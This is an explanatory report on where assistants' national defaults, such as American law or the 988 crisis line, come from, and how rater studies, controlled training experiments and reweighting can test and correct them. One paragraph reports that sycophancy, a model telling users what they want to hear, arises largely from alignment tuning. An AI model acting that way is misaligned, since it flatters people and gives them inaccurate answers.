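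| Alignment method | Country averages when invariance is only approximate | Several questions and many countries | Goes wrong if most questions work differently |
| Anchoring vignettes | Use of the scale | A few extra items for every rater | Assumes that raters everywhere see the vignettes alike |
| Interviews | What raters understood and assumed | Perhaps 10 to 20 raters per country | Too few people to estimate how common a reading is |

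The sample sizes are rules of thumb. In a DIF test, a researcher matches raters who flagged similar numbers of anchor items and compares how often the matched raters from each country flag the item being tested. With the pepper spray figures, about 45 matched raters per country would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A researcher testing 50 items needs a stricter cutoff to avoid false alarms, which raises the required sample to about 100 per country.

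The alignment method suits studies with dozens of countries. The researcher starts with a model in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. A computer then searches for the country averages that leave most of those loadings and intercepts nearly equal and a few very different, rather than many moderately different. This works if only a few questions function differently across countries. If a country's laws made its raters stricter on most of the questions, the researcher would mistake the effect of the law for a general concern about harm.

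Anchoring vignettes deal with the use of the scale. Every rater scores a few fixed examples as well as the answer under study, and the researcher records where that answer falls among them. Suppose the examples are a rude remark, advice to a sleepy driver to keep going and advice to mix bleach with ammonia:

| | Rude remark | Sleepy driver | Bleach and ammonia | Answer under study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
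| Rater in Manila | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rater in Leeds | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The two raters gave the answer under study raw scores of 1 and 3, but both think it is as harmful as the advice to the sleepy driver. The correction works only if each rater uses the scale the same way for the examples and the answer, and if raters in both places think the examples are equally serious. A vignette about pepper spray would therefore distort the correction, because the law on pepper spray differs between the two places.

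Interviews are the easiest way to find out what a rating meant. An interviewer can ask which country the rater imagined the user was in, which law they had in mind and what would have made the answer acceptable. The replies would quickly show whether raters disagreed because they had different laws in mind, as they might about pepper spray, or because they understood a word differently, as they might with "torch", which means a flashlight in British English. Raters may invent reasons afterwards, so it is better to ask during the task, or to have a larger group choose from a short list of reasons.

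Few datasets support all of these checks. Raters in D3 judged only how offensive each comment is, so the data can't be used for a factor analysis, which needs several questions about the same comment. Raters in DICES-990 answered many questions about each conversation, but they came from just two countries.

### Separating strictness from content in hate speech ratings

Researchers have applied these ideas most thoroughly to a collection of 50,000 social media comments. For *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) analyzed ratings from about 10,000 people, who had answered ten questions about the comments, on matters from disrespect to genocide. They used a Rasch model, a relative of the DIF formula above:

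log odds of giving a rating instead of the one below it = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's threshold − step's difficulty

A question is difficult if only very hateful comments score highly on it, as with the question about genocide. The rater's threshold measures how strict they are in general. A rater with a high threshold needs more convincing that any comment is hateful. A companion paper, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022), describes how the comments' hatefulness scores are adjusted for this threshold. If one rater compared two comments, the threshold would cancel out.

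The researchers then tested whether raters responded differently depending on whom a comment targeted, an effect that would not cancel out. They estimated separate thresholds for comments about Black people and about white people, using 4,276 raters who had judged both. With hatefulness held constant, the median Black rater's odds of giving a higher rating were 1.42 times as large when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97.

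In a second analysis of eight racial groups, raters in most groups were more likely to see hatefulness in comments about their own group, but the result was statistically significant only for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters. This resembles the "home match" effect that a study of crisis lines would look for. Because the groups are racial, not national, the result shows that the method can detect such effects, but not that nationality produces one.

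A developer who had checked only agreement among raters would have missed the pattern, because Sachdeva and colleagues found that Black and white raters had similar levels of agreement within their groups. The analysis also needed a lot of data. Even with 55,603 ratings and 64 combinations of rater group and target group, most of the combinations in which raters judged comments about a different group showed no significant effect. A study of 20 countries' raters and 20 countries' laws would have 400 combinations, so estimating a single home-match effect, as in the crisis line design, would be more practical than estimating a separate effect for each combination.

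The Rasch model detects differences between raters but doesn't explain them. Black raters may judge the same insult more harshly, or they may recognize insults that other raters miss. A developer could reduce differences in recognition, but not in harshness, by explaining the terms to all raters.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) gave the same ten questions to nine language models, so its results are relevant to AI feedback as well as human ratings. Overall, all nine had a lower threshold for seeing hatefulness than the median human rater, but not on every question. They were generally less ready than expected to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide, and more ready to call it "hate speech". Some of the largest disagreements with people suggested that the models read the severe questions more literally.

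The models also used the scale incorrectly. Each step up a five-point scale should require a more hateful comment than the step before, but on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models' steps had no consistent order. The models still agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.758 for violence. Raters can agree because they share the same odd habit, so high agreement among American raters, or among AI judges, doesn't show that a safety scale works.

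These faults would matter less for comparing two comments. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a hatefulness scale from the models' ratings alone, it ranked comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a correlation of 0.916. A developer would do better using the models to sort comments by hatefulness than to decide which comments pass a fixed limit.

### Ratings with no stable judgment behind them

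All these methods assume that raters have a judgment to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often untrue of the ratings used in RLHF. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and considered only one a genuine but unsettled view.

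These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings, and they depend on the researchers' own reading of each case. Eighteen of the 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks and similar remarks, and none concerned questions of opinion or values. The cases are therefore weak evidence that people have no views about safety.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and a person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

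The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13.2 points lower on average than those of the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure shows that the choice of raters can change many labels, but it doesn't measure whether the new labels are better. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale has plenty. If people in one country tend to avoid the ends of the scale, a filter for consistency would remove more of them and make the remaining pool harsher and less international. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

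Unstable ratings usually make a difference between countries look smaller. If a fifth of the raters in both countries had labeled the pepper spray answer at random, the 32% and 61% would have become 36% and 59%. But unstable ratings can also create a difference if they are more common in one country. If 90% of careful raters everywhere call an answer unsafe, a country where a fifth of the raters guess would show 82%, which researchers could mistake for a more relaxed attitude to danger. Researchers can check for this by repeating some items later in the task and comparing how stable the answers are in each country.

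### Whether a failed test rules out a comparison

International surveys often fail tests of measurement invariance, and researchers dispute how much that matters. The dispute includes the World Values Survey, which the cultural zones are based on.

The methodologist Maksim Rudnev and a colleague tried to test the survey's index of self-expression values, one axis of the zone map, for measurement invariance across countries. Rudnev (2016) reports in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that the models never reached a solution because "there was too much non-invariance". Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, which found that the survey's value scales lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies.

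Christian Welzel, the political scientist who drew the map with Ronald Inglehart, thinks such tests prove much less than their users believe. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that a main cause of failure is that the scales have fixed ends. When nearly everyone in a country chooses the top of a scale, their answers can vary together only a little. The questions then seem less related there than in a country where opinion is divided, even if people in both countries understand them identically.

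Suppose that the attitudes behind two yes-or-no questions are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 in both countries. The correlation between the answers is 0.33 in a country where half the people say yes to each question, but about 0.20 in one where 95% do. A simple factor analysis would find different loadings in the two countries, even though the underlying relationship is the same.

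Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that this is a problem with the simple analysis. Factor models for ordered categories can allow for the ends of the scale because they estimate the relationship between the underlying attitudes, which is 0.5 in both countries. However, these models need many respondents when only 5% choose the rarer answer.

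The two sides also disagree about whether value scales are reflective or formative. In a reflective scale, an underlying trait causes the answers, so the answers should be correlated. In a formative scale, the researcher defines the total as the sum of its parts, much as a price index combines the prices of bread and rent, and the parts don't have to move together. Welzel and colleagues treat value scales as formative. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's group doesn't justify this choice well enough in theory and ignores how much harder formative scales are to validate.

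Safety ratings could be reflective or formative. If raters form an overall impression of harm that influences all their ratings, the scale is reflective and invariance tests make sense. If a developer's rule is that an AI's answer is unsafe when it fails any one of several checks, such as lawfulness or medical accuracy, the label is formative. The failures then don't need to be correlated in the same way in every country. But each check still has to mean the same thing to every rater, and a test based on correlations between the checks can't establish that.

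Welzel prefers to judge a scale by whether it relates to other things as theory predicts. In a reply published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Rudnev, 2016), he complains that researchers reject scales with strong "external linkages" because their questions don't fit together well enough. But a bias can also produce the expected links. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* makes this case with simulations, research on response styles and data from the World Values Survey. For example, if people in richer countries used a scale differently, the scores would correlate with wealth even if the values did not.

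*Against the Mainstream*, a rejoinder from Welzel's side, repeats that differences in group averages on such scales can produce non-invariance by arithmetic alone. The notice for the talk *Measurement Equivalence?* lists Welzel as vice-president of the World Values Survey Association, so he has a professional stake in the outcome. But the arithmetic is sound, and it applies to safety data. Many offensiveness ratings in D3 are close to the bottom of the scale, so a simple invariance test could fail partly for that reason. That possibility isn't evidence that the scale works, and researchers would still need vignettes or interviews to find out what raters meant.

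The dispute matters less if researchers use the cultural zones only to group countries. D3's raters in the African-Islamic zone gave the same comments higher offensiveness scores than raters in the English-speaking zone did. That is true whatever the survey measured, though raters in the two zones could have used the offensiveness scale differently. The claim that values caused the gap is less certain, because it depends on the survey having measured the same values in both zones.

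The four quadrants are more vulnerable to differences in how people in each country use the survey's scales. Saakyan and colleagues assign a country to a quadrant by whether its average on each axis is above or below zero, and comparing averages requires scalar invariance. Without it, a country near zero on either axis could be put in the wrong quadrant, along with all its raters. The estimate of culturally sensitive items depends on these assignments.

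Researchers could test how much this matters by moving the borderline countries between groups and recalculating the estimate. For questions about crisis lines, tax or employment law, they can avoid the problem by grouping raters by country of residence, or by state or province where the law varies within a country. For example, raters living in Britain are subject to the same pepper spray law regardless of how they answer a values survey.

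## Finding out whether the raters caused the default

The raters may not have caused an assistant's American default, even if most of them are American and prefer American answers. Pretraining text, written guidelines or another part of the process could have produced it. To find the cause, a researcher has to change one part of the training, keep everything else the same and see whether the default changes.

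### What each explanation predicts

| Possible cause | What a researcher should see if it is responsible |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model already has the default, and different base models keep different defaults after training on the same ratings |
| Supervised examples | The default appears or grows when the model trains on sample answers, before preference tuning |
| Raters' countries | The default changes when people in another country rate the same answers under the same guidelines |
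| Written guidelines | The default changes when the same raters follow different guidelines |
| AI feedback | The default resembles that of the model that judged the answers, and changes when the developer replaces the judge or its principles |
| Product settings | The default appears in the app but disappears when a researcher runs the model without it |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, pretraining could give a model a mild preference for American law, and raters could then strengthen it. So the aim is to estimate how much each cause contributes. The prompts within each comparison also have to be in the same language, because Wang and Suresh found that switching between English and Chinese was enough to change which country a model assumed.

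### Comparing a model before and after tuning

Developers of open models often publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. A researcher can test each checkpoint to see when the default appears. Base models may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so it is easier to compare probabilities, which works at every stage. The researcher gives each checkpoint an opening such as "If you are thinking about suicide, call" and measures how likely it is to continue with 988 or with 116 123.

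Ryan and colleagues used this design in 2024 to study opinions. For 245 survey questions answered by people in seven countries, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who had chosen it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more closely Llama 2 matched Americans than it matched people in three other countries. A negative figure means that it matched the other country better.

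| Compared with | Llama 2 base model | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other three chat models in the study also agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before tuning, and more with Americans afterwards. Agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, did not change significantly. These were small models from 2023, and the questions were about opinions, not laws or services. But the results show that further training can move a base model towards American views.

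A model's shift towards American opinion doesn't show that American raters caused it. Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr all shifted this way, although their preference labels came from GPT-4, not people. Llama 2 Chat did learn from human ratings, but Meta never released the version from after supervised fine-tuning and before preference tuning, so outsiders can't tell which step caused its shift.

A default can also grow during preference tuning when raters have no national preference. Suppose, with invented figures, that before tuning a model gives American rules in 24% of its answers, one other country's rules in 6% and general principles in the remaining 70%. Raters everywhere prefer specific answers to general ones, whichever country they describe, and tuning triples the odds of a specific answer relative to a general one. The weights become 72, 18 and 70, which add up to 160, so the share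 of American answers rises from 24% to 45%. Someone comparing the model before and after tuning could easily conclude that the raters had favored American law.

Before tuning, 80% of the answers that committed to one country were American, and the share was still 80% afterwards. If raters had preferred American rules as such, it would have gone up. Researchers should therefore check for this preference by tracking the American share of single-country answers as well as the American share of all answers.

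Other before-and-after studies disagree about which stage matters most, probably because they measured different things. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' positions on contested topics such as abortion. The supervised examples set those positions, and preference tuning then barely changed them, whichever of three tuning methods and two widely used preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) was used. Perhaps raters had little chance to express a view because few of the comparisons in those datasets offered answers on opposite sides of an issue.

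Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, seems instead to come largely from tuning. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), most base models rarely gave in to the hints that swayed the tuned versions. Since biases may arise at different stages, researchers can't use findings about abortion or sycophancy to work out when a jurisdictional default appeared. They have to test the checkpoints on questions about law or crisis lines.

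### A reward model that ranked countries as Americans do

The most striking apparent evidence of American raters' influence comes from Starling's reward model. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 Reddit questions that asked for the name of a country, such as which has the best flag or which people never want to visit. They had the reward model score 181 countries as answers to each question, then averaged each country's rank across the questions, reversing the order for negative ones.

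They then compared the reward model's ranking with two Gallup polls in which about 1,000 American adults rated how favorably they viewed a list of countries. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.926 with the 2017 poll and 0.849 with the 2023 poll. Britain, Canada, Japan and France came near the top of both the model's ranking and the Americans', and North Korea came last in both.

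The reward model's labels also came from GPT-4, so it can't have learned the tastes of American raters directly from them. American raters could still have influenced it indirectly, because GPT-4 was trained partly on human ratings. But GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of American text, and the correlation can't separate the effects of the ratings and the text.

The match is also less complete than the correlations suggest, because Gallup asked about only 21 countries. Across the full list, the reward model scored Morocco, the United States, Slovenia and New Zealand highest, and it isn't obvious why Americans would rank Morocco and Slovenia so high.

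More importantly, the assistant trained with this reward model did not adopt its ranking. The researchers ranked countries by the probability each language model assigned to them as answers, and the rankings fell into two groups according to base model. Starling's ranking resembled those of the other models built on Mistral and correlated poorly with its own reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning included too few questions of this kind for the reward model to change the answers.

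The same could happen with crisis lines. NVIDIA told the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference to skip questions about suicide, so an assistant tuned on that dataset alone might still give whatever hotline its base model usually gave. A researcher who finds a national preference in a reward model should therefore also check whether the tuning prompts covered the topic and whether the finished assistant behaves any differently.

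### Separating the raters from the base model

A two-by-two experiment can estimate the effect of the raters and the effect of the base model together. The researcher takes two base models and two sets of ratings, one from Americans and one from people elsewhere, and trains all four combinations. Both groups must rate the same pairs of answers to the same prompts, under the same guidelines. Suppose that these are the shares of answers that apply US rules when the user has named no country (the figures are invented):

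| | American raters | Raters from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 60% | 50% |
| Base model B | 40% | 30% |

Changing the raters makes a 10-point difference with either base model (60 − 50 for A and 40 − 30 for B). Changing the base model makes a 20-point difference with either set of raters (60 − 40 for the Americans and 50 − 30 for the others), which is twice the effect of changing the raters.

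Without the other two combinations, the researcher could have overestimated the raters' effect. If one company used model A with American raters and another used model B with raters from elsewhere, an outsider would see 60% and 30%, and might attribute the whole 30-point gap to the raters, although they account for only a third of it. Audits of finished products always have this problem, because companies differ in their base models, raters, guidelines and much else.

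The raters' effect may instead depend on the model. If model B gave American answers 40% of the time with both sets of raters, the raters would affect model A's answers but not model B's. Statisticians call this an interaction. It could arise if model B had learned little about other countries' laws, so that raters from those countries had no good non-American answers to choose.

Percentage points can also understate the raters' effect when a default is already strong. The formula for preference tuning implies that ratings multiply the odds of an answer. In the example, the American ratings multiply the odds of an American answer by about 1.5 with either base model. If a model already gave American answers 95% of the time, the same factor would raise that figure only to 96.6%. A researcher who looked only at percentages could think the raters had almost no influence, so the odds are worth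 reporting too.

Chance is another difficulty, because training the same model twice on the same data can give different results, depending partly on the random seed, a number that sets things like the order of the examples. If repeated runs typically differ from their average by 5 points, an experiment with one run for each combination would estimate the 10-point rater effect with a 95% interval of about 0 to 20 points. Five runs for each combination would narrow it to about 6 to 14.

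The researcher also needs to know how much two models would differ if nationality had no effect. One way to find out is to split the American raters into two groups at random and train a model on each group's ratings. If those two models differ as much as the American and non-American ones do, the original difference is probably due to the particular people in each group rather than their nationality.

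Finally, the 20-point base-model effect may be due to model size or design rather than pretraining text, since two base models usually differ in all three. To isolate the effect of the text, a developer would have to pretrain the same model twice on different collections, which is much more expensive than retraining a finished base model on new ratings.

### What swapping the training data has shown

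Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a two-by-two experiment of this kind on cognitive biases, such as choosing a larger number after seeing a large number in the question. They trained each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases.

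The models' patterns of bias followed the base model more than the tuning data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when items form tight, separate groups and is near 0 when they don't. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 when they grouped them by tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. All three scores are low, so even models with the same base varied a good deal. They found the same pattern in models that other people had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

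The experiment is a good template, but it didn't test preference data or national assumptions. Its datasets consisted of instructions with sample answers, and OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as training text. It does show that researchers shouldn't expect new tuning data to erase what a base model has learned.

Christian and colleagues come closer to answering the question about raters, because they trained different base models on identical preference data. They gave reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores for words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", with those for words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". Among ten leading public reward models, the Llama-based ones ranked the achievement words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the relationship words lower. The difference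 was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect.

The public reward models had learned from a variety of datasets, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. More data helped, and they estimate that it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap.

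Even that amount wasn't always enough. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama ones after more than 100,000 comparisons. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000, but that group's training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

The reward models in the controlled experiment started from the chat versions of Llama and Gemma, which Meta and Google had already tuned, so the gap could have come from the companies' own raters. The researchers checked the models as they were before any tuning and found the same split in the word probabilities.

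For jurisdictional defaults, this means a developer could hire an international rater pool and still end up with much of the base model's original preference. But the researchers never varied the raters' countries, so they estimated only the base-model half of the two-by-two experiment. They also studied single words about values, measuring a preference between "love" and "freedom" rather than between the crisis lines 988 and 116 123.

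### Tuning models on different groups' ratings

The other half of the experiment keeps the base model fixed and changes the raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people, of whom 563 lived in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, scoring each answer for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

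Country made no significant difference to any of the five scores once the researchers had allowed for gender, age, politics and ethnicity. The results appear in the paper's supplement:

| What people rated | Odds of a higher rating, Germans compared with Americans | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 0.325 |
| Helpfulness | 0.86 | 0.073 |
| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.766 |
| Stereotyping | 0.89 | 0.119 |
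| Emotional awareness | 1.08 | 0.333 |

These figures don't prove that Germans and Americans agree. The p-value for toxicity implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.80 to 1.07. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's, a statistically significant difference, and the interval doesn't rule out a national difference of that size. The Germans also read machine-translated versions of the answers, so the comparison mixes country with language. Germany is a fairly easy case too, since it is a rich Western country, and Ryan and colleagues found that tuning neither favored nor penalized its opinions relative to American ones.

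Ali and colleagues then tuned seven models on the ratings of different groups, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and white with Black raters. They did not compare Germans with Americans, so they did not directly test whether a rater's country affects the finished model.

It does provide good evidence that raters' characteristics can affect how a model behaves. Models tuned on women's ratings were less toxic than those tuned on men's, and models tuned on liberal or white raters' scores showed more emotional awareness than those tuned on conservative or Black raters' scores. The differences were between 3.4 and 5.0 percentage points. Each group supplied the same number of ratings, and the researchers assigned answers to raters at random, so the groups should not have rated systematically different material.

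In all three comparisons, the group that had judged the original answers more harshly produced the better-scoring model. Women had rated the answers more toxic, and liberal and white raters had rated them less emotionally aware. So the result could partly reflect overall strictness, which doesn't cancel out here because people scored answers one at a time. A group's preference for its own country's hotline would have to affect the model in another way.

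How the researchers processed the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote improved the toxicity score by 0.084, while using women's ratings instead of men's improved it by 0.035. A developer who changes both supplier and country could easily change how it combines ratings too, and then mistakenly attribute the result to the new raters.

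In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues divided the raters in PRISM by country. For each of seven countries (Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa), they tuned an existing reward model on some residents' preferences and tested how well it predicted the choices of others. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

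| Reward model | Average accuracy before | After tuning on the country's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 58.55% | 62.12% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 62.55% | 62.86% |

National ratings helped the smaller and older OpenAssistant model, but made little difference to Tülu 3. The averages also combine gains and losses. OpenAssistant's accuracy rose from 51.64% to 60.93% for Mexico but fell from 64.06% to 61.80% for South Africa.

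Even the larger gain isn't clear evidence of national preferences, because the researchers didn't test models tuned on one country's ratings on another country's. A reward model tuned on Chilean ratings may have become better at judging PRISM conversations in general, in which case it would have improved just as much at predicting Mexicans' choices. To find out, a researcher would test all seven tuned models on all seven countries' ratings. If nationality matters, each model should improve most on its own country's ratings.

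The test groups were also small. The researchers held back about 15% of each country's participants, so a country with 40 people would have had only six in its test group, and one unusual person could noticeably change the result. Because everyone in PRISM wrote their own prompts, the countries differed in what people asked about as well as in what they preferred.

Oh and colleagues looked at examples on which a country's raters disagreed with the original reward model. Many of the differences they chose to emphasize in training concerned tone, style or depth of explanation, and few concerned facts. Training on data like this could plausibly let raters' nationality affect how cautious or blunt an assistant sounds, but it is unlikely to teach the model which tax law to apply.

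### Changing only the guidelines

Guidelines are much easier to test than pretraining, because the developer doesn't have to change the model or the raters. In each country, the researcher gives a random half of the raters the usual guidelines and the other half a version with one extra rule, such as to mark down any answer that assumes a country the user hasn't named. The researcher then trains a model on each set of ratings.

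| | American raters | Raters from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Usual guidelines | 60% | 50% |
| Guidelines with the extra rule | 26% | 24% |

In this invented example, the rule cuts the average share of American answers from 55% to 25% and the difference between the two groups from 10 points to 2. Rewriting a paragraph of the guidelines would then reduce American answers more than hiring raters in another country. If the 10-point difference remained, the raters were probably relying on habits or knowledge that the guidelines did not affect.

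The effect probably depends on the subject. Raters have little room to interpret a rule about hotlines, but an instruction to be "appropriately cautious" leaves each of them to decide what is appropriate. Guidelines about when to send someone to hospital might have only a partial effect, as the definition of offensive language did in Davani and colleagues' study.

This experiment also helps identify who was responsible for the default. If an assistant's default follows the guidelines, the nationality of the people who wrote them may matter more than the nationality of the raters.

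### When a model does the rating

With AI feedback, the judging model usually picks the answer that better fits a written principle. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, works this way. Ali and colleagues criticize such methods for fixing the principles in advance, which bypasses human disagreement.

The question about raters' nationality then becomes a question about the judge and the people who wrote the principles. Suppose a principle tells the judge to prefer the answer that is less likely to help someone break the law, but doesn't name a country. The judge has to assume one. If it assumes American law, it may reject advice that is legal where the user lives, or approve advice that is legal only in the United States. The people who wrote the principle may have had no national preference and just not thought to specify whose law they meant.

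An AI judge can also make a default more uniform than human raters would. In the invented rater pool that was 90% American, raters still chose against the 988 answer 29% of the time. A single AI judge might choose 988 every time, so the reward model's training data would contain no disagreement.

Researchers can study the influence of an AI judge and its principle faster than that of human raters, because a judge can label the same pairs again within hours. They can keep the principle and replace the judge, or keep the judge and add "under the law where the user lives" to the principle. They should also audit the judge's own answers. If GPT-4, for example, gave American answers to questions that didn't mention a country and also preferred American answers when judging other answers, it would be a plausible source of the default in models that learned from its labels.

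Human raters may still be part of the explanation, because they may have helped train the judge. Their influence would then reach the new assistant indirectly, mixed with everything else the judge has learned. Replacing the judge shows whether the judge affects the default, but not which part of the judge's training gave it the preference. To find that out, the researcher would have to repeat the two-by-two experiment on the judge.

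Human labels may damage a model's knowledge of different populations less than AI labels do. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer the World Values Survey as people from 59 countries would. Preference data from human raters generally preserved the models' accuracy better than data from AI judges, although neither systematically improved it. The researchers told the models which country to imitate, so the study measures what a model can do on request. An assistant that imitates Kenyans well could still assume that every user is American.

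### The likely cause of each kind of default

For law, pretraining text is the most likely main cause, and raters probably play a smaller part. In Wang and Suresh's one-answer test in English, Chinese companies' models used American rules more often than American companies' models did. If American raters were the main cause, the American companies' models should have had the stronger default. This evidence is indirect, because the Chinese developers may have trained on English preference data or on labels and answers from American models. Meta has published the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was in that audit, so a researcher could check fairly easily whether the model already favored American law before rater feedback.

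Raters could still leave a mistaken legal default in place if they don't know enough law to notice it. In that case, the developer needs raters who know the relevant law, whatever their nationality.

The raters' role is hardest to establish for defaults about crisis lines, and perhaps least important there. Companies can write rules that override anything the model learned from ratings. Without such a rule, a model could learn to say 988 from American web pages, and American raters could reinforce it. Blaming the raters for a wrong number is a guess, because no published experiment has asked raters from different countries to choose between answers that differ only in the hotline and then trained models on their choices.

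Raters' nationality is most plausible as a cause, though still unproven, for thresholds such as how serious a symptom must be before an assistant recommends the emergency room. Raters have only their own judgment to go by on these matters, and people in different countries differ in how readily they call something harmful. Ali and colleagues also showed that different groups' ratings can change a model's tone and toxicity. However, the same study found no significant difference between Germans and Americans, and a rater's general tendency to be strict should largely cancel out when they compare two answers.

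Wong's headache case would make a good test. A researcher could give raters in Japan and the United States the same prompts and guidelines, ask them to choose between an answer recommending a doctor's appointment and one recommending the emergency room, and tune a separate copy of the same base model on each country's choices. The researcher would then describe a new patient to both models, in the same language and without naming a country, and count how often each recommended the emergency room.

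## Changing the training data

A developer who suspects that raters contributed to a national default can change the preference data without repeating pretraining. Reweighting the existing ratings is the cheapest correction. Recruiting raters in other countries costs more, and learning each country's preferences separately requires even more ratings. Writing new examples about local law and custom is the most expensive option because it requires people who know the subject.

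### Reweighting existing ratings

Pollsters routinely use post-stratification, which reweights answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of a target population. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply it to rater pools. Each rating gets the weight

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the rater pool

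In the earlier invented example, 75% of American raters and 35% of other raters preferred the answer with 988, and 90% of the pool was American. Suppose 5% of the assistant's users are American. Each American rating then gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.90, or 0.056, and every other rating gets 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. The weighted share preferring 988 falls from 71% to 37%, the same as if 5% of the pool had been American.

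The developer pays for this in precision. *weightflow* (2026), which describes a software package for survey weighting, gives a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish that is equivalent to

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 1,000 comparisons, 900 of them by Americans, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 9,028. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 9,028, or about 111. The margin of error on the 37% is therefore about 9 percentage points, instead of the 3 points that 1,000 equally weighted comparisons would give. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) notes that weights near zero come close to discarding the data they apply to. Here, all 900 comparisons by Americans have such weights.

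Even 111 may be an overestimate. If five people made all 100 non-American comparisons, those five now determine 95% of the result. Weighting also can't add the views of Australians if the pool has none.

Eckman and colleagues tested reweighting in a simulation with 3,000 tweets. They simulated two equally common types of rater, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive, and trained classifiers on balanced and unbalanced pools of raters. To correct an unbalanced pool, they duplicated the ratings from the underrepresented type. The classifier's predicted probabilities then matched the population about as well as they did with a balanced pool.

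The correction made little difference to the classifier's yes-or-no decisions. It also didn't clearly improve results for hate speech, a rarer label, except on borderline tweets. Questions about crisis lines are also rare in most preference data, so reweighting probably won't help much with them.

The simulated imbalance was also mild, at two to one. By Kish's formula, nine weighted ratings still carried as much information as eight unweighted ones. In the crisis line example, each non-American comparison has to count 171 times as much as an American one. The two kinds of rater in the simulation also differed only in strictness, which cancels out when one person compares two answers.

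Weights can also lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced neural networks early in training but had less and less effect later, as long as the network could fit all its examples. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small later project, found a similar pattern with images. Weights should keep more of their effect when raters disagree about the same pair of answers, because no model can fit both ratings. But many preference datasets have only one rating for each pair, and a large reward model may memorize them all. The developer can check for this by setting aside some comparisons and seeing whether the trained reward model's predictions on them are near 37% or still near 71%.

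No set of weights can make the assistant's answer depend on where the user is. If the reweighting works perfectly with β at 0.5, the assistant names 988 about 26% of the time, whoever is asking. An American in crisis is then less likely to get the right number than before, and a Briton still gets the wrong one about a quarter of the time. If the developer had weighted the ratings to match a mostly British user base, the assistant would have learned a British default.

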